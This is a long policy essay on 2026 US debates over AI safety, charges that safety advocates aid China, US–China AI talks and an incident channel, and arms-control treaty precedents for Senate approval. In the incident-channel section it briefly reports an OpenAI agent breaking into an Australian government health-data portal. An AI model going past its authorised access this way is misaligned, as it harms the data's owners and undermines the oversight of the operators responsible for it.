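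Lyman's largest claim was that American nonprofits supported by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai, had taken part in 21 local campaigns that contributed to delays or cuts affecting $23.6 billion of proposed investment. Even if this is true, the sum is only about 3% of the nearly $700 billion that Sanders said four AI companies would spend on data centres this year. Lyman's claim also doesn't establish how many of the projects would have failed anyway. Masley (2026) reviewed the evidence in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and found one or two places where such groups had helped to block a project, alongside many angry residents. Masley is a pro-market blogger with no obvious wish to excuse opponents of data centres.

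Lyman himself told Congress that "Americans have genuine concerns" about the construction. Some of the accusers were less careful. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who has invested in a huge data centre in Utah, said he had found two Chinese "cells" there. One, he said, was the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah. Brumfiel reported that the group's tax records showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years.

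The accusation also applies to many of Trump's own voters. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, put Republican leaders' share of data-centre opposition at 55%. Populist groups such as Humans First could face the same charge as easily as Sanders.

### Trump's remark

On 14 September, the day before the Assembly, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He was responding mainly to American executives. Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development that weekend, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

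Trump said that China was pleased, but did not claim that it had organised anything. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he blamed Democrats for stoking the panic. David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. Trump's remark about China fits its targets badly. Amodei wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, and Altman had just asked for the government's help with "international coordination", which would make little sense if he wanted America to slow down alone.

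The Chinese government did not sound especially pleased. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 reported his answer in *特朗普竟污蔑：令人作呕的阴谋，只有中国会高兴* (2026). Diplomats don't usually gloat, so his answer is weak evidence of what Beijing privately thought. About ten days later, Trump himself agreed with Xi to set up an AI safety channel.

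### What safety rules would cost

Bannon responds to the charge by saying he needs no lessons about the Chinese Communist Party from accelerationists. His years of campaigning against the Party make this a good answer to anyone who doubts his loyalty. It doesn't answer Warner or Speaker Johnson, because he could detest Beijing and still support a policy that helps it.

Whether safety rules would help Beijing depends on what they cost. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of testing AI models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do this testing, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about a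 thousandth to the training cost.

People at AI companies told Alexander that paperwork, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested that all of it together would add 1% to the cost of training. He added another 1% for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. He thought the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. If training costs 2% more, that lead falls to about 9.8 times.

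Alexander also equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% difference in computing power equals three to six days. A company could avoid even this delay by spending 2% more.

The table compares his estimate with larger changes. He raised the possibility of ten rules that each cause a 10% loss, and the table assumes that these losses compound. The estimate for chip sales comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank he cites, and covers the computing power each country would add in 2026. The estimate for the data-centre freeze uses an invented growth rate for China.

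| Change | American lead in computing power |
|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 times |
| Rules that add 1% to training costs | 9.9 times |
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 3.9 times |
| Two-year freeze on American data centres while China's computing power doubles each year | 2.5 times |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 times |

Alexander raised chip sales because Sacks, who cited the race with China in opposing safety rules, also worked to loosen export controls. At Lyman's hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, made a similar point when she asked Congress to examine Trump's handling of chip exports.

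The large American lead in computing power seems to have lasted into 2026. According to Yusuf Mahmood, all Chinese owners together have about a fifth as much as Google alone. But that advantage may give American companies a shorter head start than Alexander thought, since Mahmood put Chinese models only about seven months behind. Rules that cost companies money would still hardly matter, but delays could. A compulsory 60-day wait before each release would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month lead.

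The larger problem is that Alexander's 2% cost estimate can't be used to defend the bigger demands now being made. He was estimating the cost of laws such as California's SB 53, which mostly require companies to publish safety policies, test their models and report dangers. Sanders now wants to freeze data centres, pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. He announced the proposed ban on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

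The estimate also covers little of what the populists want. Alexander thought the United States was more likely to lose its advantage in using AI, in places such as factories, schools and hospitals, than its advantage in training models. He warned that rules on everyday uses could do real harm to the first advantage. Hawley and Senator Marsha Blackburn have introduced legislation to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking, according to Responsible Statecraft. Such rules may be worth having, but by Alexander's reasoning, allying with the populists makes the charge of helping China harder to dismiss.

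Supporters of a treaty instead answer that they don't want America to stop alone. PauseAI, in a passage Alexander quotes, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign. This proposal addresses Johnson's objection that China would carry on, but not the fears that America would give up its lead or that checks on compliance would fail.

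Sanders is harder to defend on this point than PauseAI. He wants a treaty, but the freeze in his data-centre bill, as Fox News describes it, would start immediately and last until Congress passed a broader set of rules. Because the freeze would limit only America, critics can fairly say that it could help China, even though they have no evidence that China asked for it.

### Votes, events and money

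There is no public evidence that the charge has changed a vote in Congress, cancelled an event or cost a safety group its funding. The panel went ahead despite Bessent's complaint, and Sanders asked for more afterwards. The Assembly met the day after Trump's post. Alliance for a Better Utah based a fundraising video on O'Leary's accusation.

The charge has had some effect on what officials and campaigners do. In June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and Trump's science advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence in the data-centre debate. Lyman got a hearing in September. Domino Theory cites reporting that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to technology executives, has paid influencers to praise AI and stoke fear of China.

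There is little sign so far that the accusations have swayed the public. Masley cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby in August 2025 but opposed it by 71% to 21% the following May. Most of the accusations came at the end of that period or after it, so the polls don't measure how voters reacted to them. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, himself a critic of Beijing, doubted that telling millions of Americans "your opinions were paid for by the CCP" would win them over.

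The charge could also work by discouraging people from speaking, which would leave little evidence. In April, Responsible Statecraft found that Sanders was the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI. Other senators may have seen what happened to him and kept quiet, but they may also have disagreed with him or, as Krueger suggested at the panel, not taken much interest.

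### Whether hawkish allies help

A safety advocate accused of helping China can point to Bannon, who is plainly not soft on the Party. Tegmark did something like this at the panel when he celebrated a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition". Sanders was still criticized. His critics ignored Bannon and attacked the left because they were angry about the presence of two Chinese guests. Bannon's reputation protects him and probably helps the case for rules on American companies, but it doesn't protect someone who shares a platform with Xue Lan.

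Some advocates sound hawkish themselves. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, said Washington should discuss AI with Beijing only "from a position of strength". He called the Chinese Communist Party "our adversary". His group works to persuade conservatives that safety and competition both matter. Steinhauser assumes that talks will happen and argues about how to conduct them, so a hawk can agree with him without ruling out an agreement.

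Alexander goes further and writes that people worried about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China". For the purposes of his article he accepts that there is a race, which makes his defence of cheap rules persuasive to hawks but would make a pause harder to defend. An advocate who has promised that safety won't make America lose its lead will have trouble asking America to stop while it is ahead, even if China stops too.

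Repeating the hawks' language therefore probably makes the charge less damaging in a fight over testing or transparency but more damaging in a fight over a treaty. Sobolik's comments fit this pattern. He was willing to discuss the harms to children, workers and local communities that matter most to populists, but not with China.

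## Official US–China talks on AI and how hawks responded

Sobolik objected to discussing AI with people tied to the Chinese Communist Party, but American officials have done so on and off since 2024. The talks began under Joe Biden, stopped when Trump returned to office, and resumed in 2026 with Trump's support. If hawkish opinion can block official dialogue, we would expect hawks to have helped cause the interruption or slowed the revival.

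### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in 2023. Officials then met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Technical experts can make little progress comparing ways of testing a model with diplomats whose job is to manage relations with Washington.

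The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing national security risks. In Geneva the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They set no date for a second meeting.

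Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks resumed, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Neither country could check whether the other was keeping to it. The agreement probably required little change from either government, since neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a computer.

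Republican hawks had few ways to stop the meeting or the understanding, because neither needed Congress's approval. Trump had already won the presidential election by the time of the Lima meeting, and the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the Biden administration had staffed the channel. A former official gave another reason in the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). He had urged Trump's transition team to continue the dialogue, but found the new administration "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested.

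This was the longest interruption in the official talks, and hostility to China does not seem to have been the main cause. The administration saw little danger in AI, a view closer to the tech right's than to Bannon's, so it had little reason to discuss the risks with anyone.

### The revival in Beijing, May 2026

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. A senior official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had in many other areas. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI.

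Chinese specialists welcomed the decision but did not expect much from it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue* called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She preferred narrow work, such as joint drills for an AI emergency and exchanges on how to evaluate models. She also worried that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

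The response on the American right was fairly mild. Robert Maginnis of the Family Research Council, who is hawkish on nearly every other issue involving China, called the conversation necessary. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, a leading Republican supporter of chip controls, wrote a letter that month about safety steps the United States could take alone. A hawk can support such steps to show concern about AI without endorsing talks. The steps don't rule out talks, and some would be useful preparation, since American officials need their own testing methods before they can compare methods with China.

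In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for bringing Chinese experts into a discussion at the Capitol. By July, four sources had told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American side in AI talks with the Chinese government, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. He evidently did not object to Americans discussing AI with Chinese officials as long as the administration conducted the talks.

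### New York and Washington, September 2026

Both governments had reasons to cancel the September talks in the weeks before them. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks. Trump wrote on the 14th that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and Bannon made his demand for a quarantine in a speech the next day. Five days later, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported that they had concentrated on trade and AI.

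China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The meeting seems to have settled little. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, had told Reuters in July that the officials might agree on a few basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Afterwards, people close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media.

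Xi arrived in Washington three days later. At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, as Sputnik's Chinese-language service reported. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking about it. The two leaders approved a permanent dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Each government then published its own account.

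*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Agreement to use the new name | Announced by the White House | Absent from the eight outcomes |
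| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no details | Agreed, with no details |

The texts are similar in substance, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the New York meeting as the first. The difference over the name could mislead campaigners against superintelligence, because the Chinese text describes a dialogue about AI in general. Neither text mentions verification, export controls or limits on development. Huxiu reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had said chip controls were not on the agenda.

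CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in charge of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

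Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua still used "AI" in its account of Xi's remarks, two months after the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to drop the term.

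The next day Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. If both governments accept this, it goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described its scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major" military actions. He also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than being in control, since an officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in a minute is still involved in the decision. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so it is unclear how far Beijing considers itself committed.

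BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne used. It also reported that Trump said he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but had not gone into what it meant. On the same trip, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The meeting is hard to read as a step toward the treaty Sanders wanted.

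It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin published an article in which Abiri, the Peking University law professor, discussed what the two countries should talk about next. Its photo caption still described the round as planned for that month. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the round took place. Officials may have met in Shenzhen alongside the leaders without publicising it, or they may not have met as planned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

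### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The channel has advanced further on paper than in practice. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state television report, says that Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society, said around the start of October that he understood the channel was already operating. Yet in his speech of 10 November, Bessent described it as something the two countries were still setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Both could be right if each government had named a contact but the two had not agreed on when to call them.

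Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November round to settle which events each country must report, how quickly, and what would happen if it did not.

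Two incidents from 2026 show why the definition matters. In the spring, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Huxiu, relying on a CNN investigation, writes that aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The chatbot had made an ordinary mistake that people believed. A channel reserved for runaway AI would not cover such a case, though it could have led to a fight between two nuclear powers.

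In the other case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June. According to Chen, OpenAI did not notice until August and told Australia only on 10 September. Washington could not have warned anyone in June because OpenAI itself did not yet know. The channel will therefore depend partly on domestic rules that make companies monitor their systems and report failures quickly. Hawks have no obvious reason to oppose such rules, though the tech right may oppose them.

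### How Beijing reads American proposals

Some people in China suspect that American proposals for limits are a trap. Freezing both countries at their current level would preserve the lead of whichever is ahead, and American officials say openly that they intend to stay ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Commerce Department announced its new rule against renting chips to Chinese companies only days before the two leaders met. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that Washington would offer a limit unless it hurt China more.

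Huxiu is similarly suspicious of the incident channel. Its author worries that Washington alone would decide what counts as a serious threat to national security. China would then have to explain its failures whenever the United States demanded it, while American companies' failures might fall below the threshold. Beijing responds by insisting on equal treatment. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted other countries to have a voice, which fits the foreign ministry's position that the United Nations should be the main forum. Trump's opposition to global rules makes that unlikely. Beijing may distrust a standard drafted in Washington for much the same reason Bessent disliked the idea of Chinese experts advising on American rules.

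Chinese officials also worry about too little regulation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that they had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. This makes their suspicion of a trap easier to overcome in some areas than in others. If Beijing worries that an American model could attack Chinese networks, it has a selfish reason to want American companies to test their models and report accidents. It has less reason to accept a cap on its own training runs while it is behind.

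Talks also benefit Beijing even if it concedes nothing. Analysts told Reuters that Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had strengthened his global position, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A hawk could cite this as evidence that dialogue is a trap for Washington. But the analysts were judging the summits as a whole, including trade and diplomacy, and a working incident channel would be worth having even if the summits also helped Xi.

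### What the hawks opposed

Reports from Washington have described Republican China hawks in Congress as falling quiet under Trump, and that seems true of their response to his diplomacy. Berkowitz's account of the September deal quotes no Republican critic. Bannon, Hawley and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party do not seem to have campaigned against the deal, although all three had spent the year warning about China and AI. Their silence doesn't prove they approved. A Republican who attacks Trump's agreement with Xi risks angering Trump, and may think a promise to talk is too minor to justify that risk.

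The hawks have been much louder about technology. Officials from Trump's first term protested when he loosened chip controls in 2025, and Banks and House Republicans promoted the chip bills of 2026. But at the time of the September summit, the public protest over chips came from Senate Democrats. Republicans joined in more openly in November, after the allegations about Jensen Huang allowed them to criticize someone other than Trump.

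This pressure may have had some effect. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips and that the H200 was still the most advanced one China could buy. The administration tightened the rules on rented computing power just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders met anyway. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new chip curbs and changing politics in Washington could still test the truce. So far, the hawks have won restrictions on technology without stopping the president's talks.

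Bannon's demand for an immediate quarantine by executive action is the closest thing to a direct test of his influence. Within two weeks of it, the executive branch had agreed to a permanent AI dialogue with Beijing. In November he got part of what he wanted on chips, but many security hawks and Democrats had been asking for that too, so it is hard to credit him with it.

### Why the talks advanced

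Opponents could not easily stop the talks because the talks needed only presidential authority. Bessent said he had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", and it needed no vote in Congress. Trump had the same authority throughout 2025 and did not use it, so that authority doesn't explain why he wanted the dialogue. Relying on it also makes the dialogue fragile, because the next president could let it lapse as easily as Trump let the Geneva channel lapse.

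Fear of what new models could do best explains the timing. The administration showed little interest in AI talks for more than a year, then began discussing an emergency channel within weeks of the debut of Mythos, and its officials gave Mythos as the reason. The White House had wanted a channel since May, and Reuters reported in July that the New York talks would happen, both before CNN published its story about the cargo ship. A Huxiu article attributes the September deal to the ship because CNN's story appeared two days before the talks. The near miss happened in the spring, so it may have influenced American officials before the public knew about it, but neither government has linked it to the deal.

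Trade bargaining mostly explains the form the talks took. Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting about tariffs, and the AI agreement appeared in the same list as $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The leaders' summits set deadlines, and both men wanted visible results from them. A dialogue is easy to announce. There is no public sign that either government traded a concession on AI for one on tariffs, and Washington kept chips out of the discussion. But if the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks would probably suffer because trade officials run them.

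Weak opposition from hawks probably helped the talks, but how much is unclear from the record. Hawks had little reason to fight a dialogue that left chip controls alone and put no limit on any American company, so the talks did not test how much resistance they could offer. Official contact with Beijing on AI took place under a president who talks constantly about beating China, which shows that hawkish opinion does not make such contact impossible. It is still plausible that fear of hawks kept the talks narrow, but Trump's own dislike of guardrails or Beijing's suspicions would explain the narrowness just as well. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to propose a limit that required inspections, money from Congress or the Senate's consent, and neither government has done so.

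## Whether hawks can make a deal with China acceptable

A treaty limiting AI would need votes from Republican senators who distrust China. They might believe a hawk more readily than a safety advocate if told that Beijing would keep its word. Political scientists use the term "hawk's advantage" for the hypothesis that a leader known as a hawk can make peace with a rival with less political damage at home than a dove would suffer. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who had made his name as an anti-communist. When he flew to Beijing in 1972 to meet Mao Zedong, most of his party went along with it. Dugan, who wants Trump to offer Xi a "Big Beautiful Treaty", compares today's AI talks to that meeting.

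### Why voters might believe a hawk

In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998), the economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi started from the fact that leaders know more about foreign rivals than voters do, because they have expert advisers and secret intelligence. Voters who can't check a deal for themselves look at who is proposing it. They learn little from a dove's support, because doves generally like deals. When a hawk, who generally dislikes deals, proposes one, voters infer that he must have seen good reasons for it.

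To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose voters think there is a 50% chance that China would keep an agreement on AI. They expect a dovish president to sign 90% of the time if intelligence reports indicate that China would comply, and 60% of the time if they indicate that it would cheat. They expect a hawkish president to sign 60% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Voters should then put the chance of compliance at 60% if the dove signs and 92% if the hawk does.

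The hawk's signature is more convincing because he is harder to please, but that also makes him reject more agreements that China would have kept. In this example, he turns down 40% of them, while the dove turns down 10%.

In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), the political scientist Kenneth Schultz added an electoral motive for hawks to negotiate. Negotiating moves a hawk toward the political centre, where there are votes to win, but it confirms what a dove's critics already thought of her, and she may have to act tough elsewhere to make up for it. Schultz traced the signalling argument to earlier work on biased advice, which found that an adviser is most useful when he recommends something he is known to dislike.

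Survey experiments support the theory as it applies to voters. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) reports a series of them, which found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation with an enemy. Respondents had more confidence in a peace initiative when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see the hawk as a moderate for doing so. The advantage held whether the initiative succeeded or failed. This is good evidence about first impressions, but respondents were not exposed to six months of Senate hearings and hostile advertising. The experiments were also about reconciliation between countries, not limits on a technology.

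Research on leaders' behavior is more mixed. Some studies find that hawks make peace and doves take a hard line, while others find that leaders mostly act as their reputations would predict. A hawk may be able to win support for a deal more easily than a dove, but may not want one.

Goldfien (2025) points out in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that this research has mostly ignored the rival leader. He argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An autocrat doesn't need to persuade voters that a deal is sound, and the officials who can remove him usually know the rival as well as he does. A dovish autocrat is therefore free to act on his preferences, and his eagerness for a deal makes him a more attractive partner. Goldfien tests this on two cases in which a hawk who answered to voters made peace with a dove who answered to few or none: Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at the end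 of the Cold War, and Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the late 1970s.

Reagan's first term supports Goldfien's point. Reagan was at least as hawkish then, but he faced three Soviet leaders before Gorbachev and signed no arms control treaty with any of them. A hawkish American president may therefore be of little use without a willing partner in Beijing. Xi has called for coordination against AI's security risks, but he gives up nothing by doing so, and nobody outside his circle knows whether he would accept inspectors.

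### What a dove has to pay

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, use a mathematical model and case studies of arms control to conclude that a dove can usually get a treaty approved, but has to give up more for it than a hawk would. They write that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, but he would have had to give up more to do it.

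In the model, a country devotes a share of its resources, m, to its military, and its rival devotes a share, r. An American politician values the result at

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + r)

The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival. The number g measures how hawkish the politician is, meaning how much they care about relative strength. Suppose both countries start at 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. The table applies the formula to a hawk with g = 0.8 and a dove with g = 0.45. Both values of g are invented.

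| | No treaty | Both sides cut | America cuts and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

The hawk and the dove both prefer a treaty the rival will honor to no treaty. If the rival is going to cheat, the hawk would rather have no treaty, but the dove would still want one, because she wanted to cut spending anyway. The Senate therefore can't tell from the dove's signature whether the rival will comply.

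A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a specialist, usually a fairly hawkish senator who knows as much about the rival as she does, because other senators follow the specialist. He can ask for something in return, which Kreps and colleagues call a side payment. His endorsement is informative even if everyone knows about the side payment, because a specialist who thought the rival would cheat would demand much more. A moderate side payment therefore suggests that he thinks the treaty is safe.

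A president can also be too hawkish for the advantage to work. If he won't accept even the smallest American cut that the rival insists on, there is no treaty to approve, so only moderate hawks help. Some hawks seem far from moderate. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank whose members have long defended a strong nuclear arsenal, held a symposium that previewed a study of "arms control myths," which the institute believes a century of experience contradicts (National Institute for Public Policy, *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology*, 2026). Good inspections will not persuade someone to endorse an AI treaty if they think arms control itself is a mistake.

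### Four treaties in the Senate

The Constitution's two-thirds rule for treaties gives the specialists their power. When all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty, so a president has to win over senators well to the hawkish side of the middle. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent. Most senators don't have time to master the details. "It hurts your head," Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida said of the SALT II treaty in 1979, explaining that senators look for somebody they can trust.

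| Treaty | President seeking approval | Senate vote | Share of voting Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 | 91% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | None | No vote |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Clinton, Democrat | 74–26 | 53% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | 32% |

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Some conservatives were furious. Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda, the same insult that the Washington Examiner later used against Sanders. Jesse Helms of North Carolina led the opposition in the Senate. Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, withheld his support at first but later backed the treaty.

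Reagan gave up little to get his 93 votes. Senators led by Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat respected on defence, insisted on clearer terms for inspections and for weapons not yet invented, and the two governments supplied them. Helms, three other Republicans and one Democrat voted no. Reagan's reputation surely helped, but so did the treaty's terms. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and Gorbachev had agreed to inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

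Jimmy Carter had a much harder time with SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. He had said in his inaugural address that he wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, and had cancelled the B-1 bomber, so hawks already thought him soft. His aides tried to win over Henry "Scoop" Jackson, the Senate's leading Democratic hawk, and let a Jackson ally represent the military on the negotiating team. The ally resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, who had presidential ambitions, also opposed the treaty.

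That left Nunn, who in the summer of 1979 offered his support in return for real increases of 4% to 5% in defence spending, when Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4% on 12 December. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on a vote. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the treaty whom Kreps and colleagues quote, thinks the Senate would have approved it in an August vote.

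The Chemical Weapons Convention is a mixed case, because George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993 and left Bill Clinton to get it through the Senate. Republicans won the Senate in 1994, and Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He argued that the most dangerous countries would stay out or cheat, and that foreign inspectors would steal American companies' secrets. Clinton's team postponed a vote in 1996 after Dole, by then the Republican candidate for president, objected.

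To win Republican votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Clinton agreed to fold the government's independent arms control agency into the State Department, as Senator Jesse Helms had long wanted, and accepted 28 conditions. Bob Dole endorsed the treaty the day before the vote. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, decided to support it after Clinton promised in writing to withdraw if other countries used the treaty to spread chemical weapons technology. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for it and 26 against.

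One of the 28 conditions bars inspectors from taking samples from American sites to laboratories outside the United States. Senators who worry about Chinese inspectors in American data centres would probably ask for similar protection, and this precedent shows that a treaty can survive such a demand. But any other member can claim the same exemption, and in an AI treaty that would include China.

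Barack Obama expected the Senate to approve New START easily. The treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the Senate had unanimously approved a treaty with similar limits under George W. Bush. Democrats held 57 seats, so Obama needed at least nine Republican votes. His team concentrated on Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, whom other Republicans trusted on the subject, and had at least 30 exchanges with him. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons and later raised this to about $85 billion, but Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the money on offer and won endorsements from Senator Bob Corker of Tennessee and the secretaries of state of the last five Republican presidents.

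Kyl's conduct should worry safety advocates who hope to win hawks' support with concessions. He got most of what he had asked for and still voted no. Congress could pass every chip bill the hawks want before anyone negotiates with China, and the hawks would then have no obligation to support an agreement. Advocates would do better to tie such concessions to a vote on the agreement, as presidents do in the model.

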